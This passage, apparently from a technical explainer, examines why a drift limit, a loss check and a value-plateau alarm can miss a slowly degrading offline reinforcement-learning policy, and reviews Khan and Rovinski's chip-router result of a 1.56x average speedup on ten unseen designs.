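The drift limit is loose, since two sets of four weights chosen independently and uniformly at random would differ by only about 0.67 on average. The check can therefore catch a policy that has moved to extreme settings, but a policy could ignore the recorded actions completely and still pass. The loss check would miss a slow decline like the one in the one-state example, where the loss falls throughout. Waiting for the value to level off has a similar weakness, because the rare action's estimate in that example settles only long after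 the policy has gone wrong.

The finished policy made the router 1.56 times as fast on average across ten chip designs that were not in the training data. There were no more rule violations than before, but the router slowed down on one design. Khan and Rovinski based the length of training on runs in which neither alarm went off, so the result doesn't show whether the alarms would have caught a decline. They don't report how earlier or later checkpoints performed, though testing them here would have required only computer time, unlike in a hospital.
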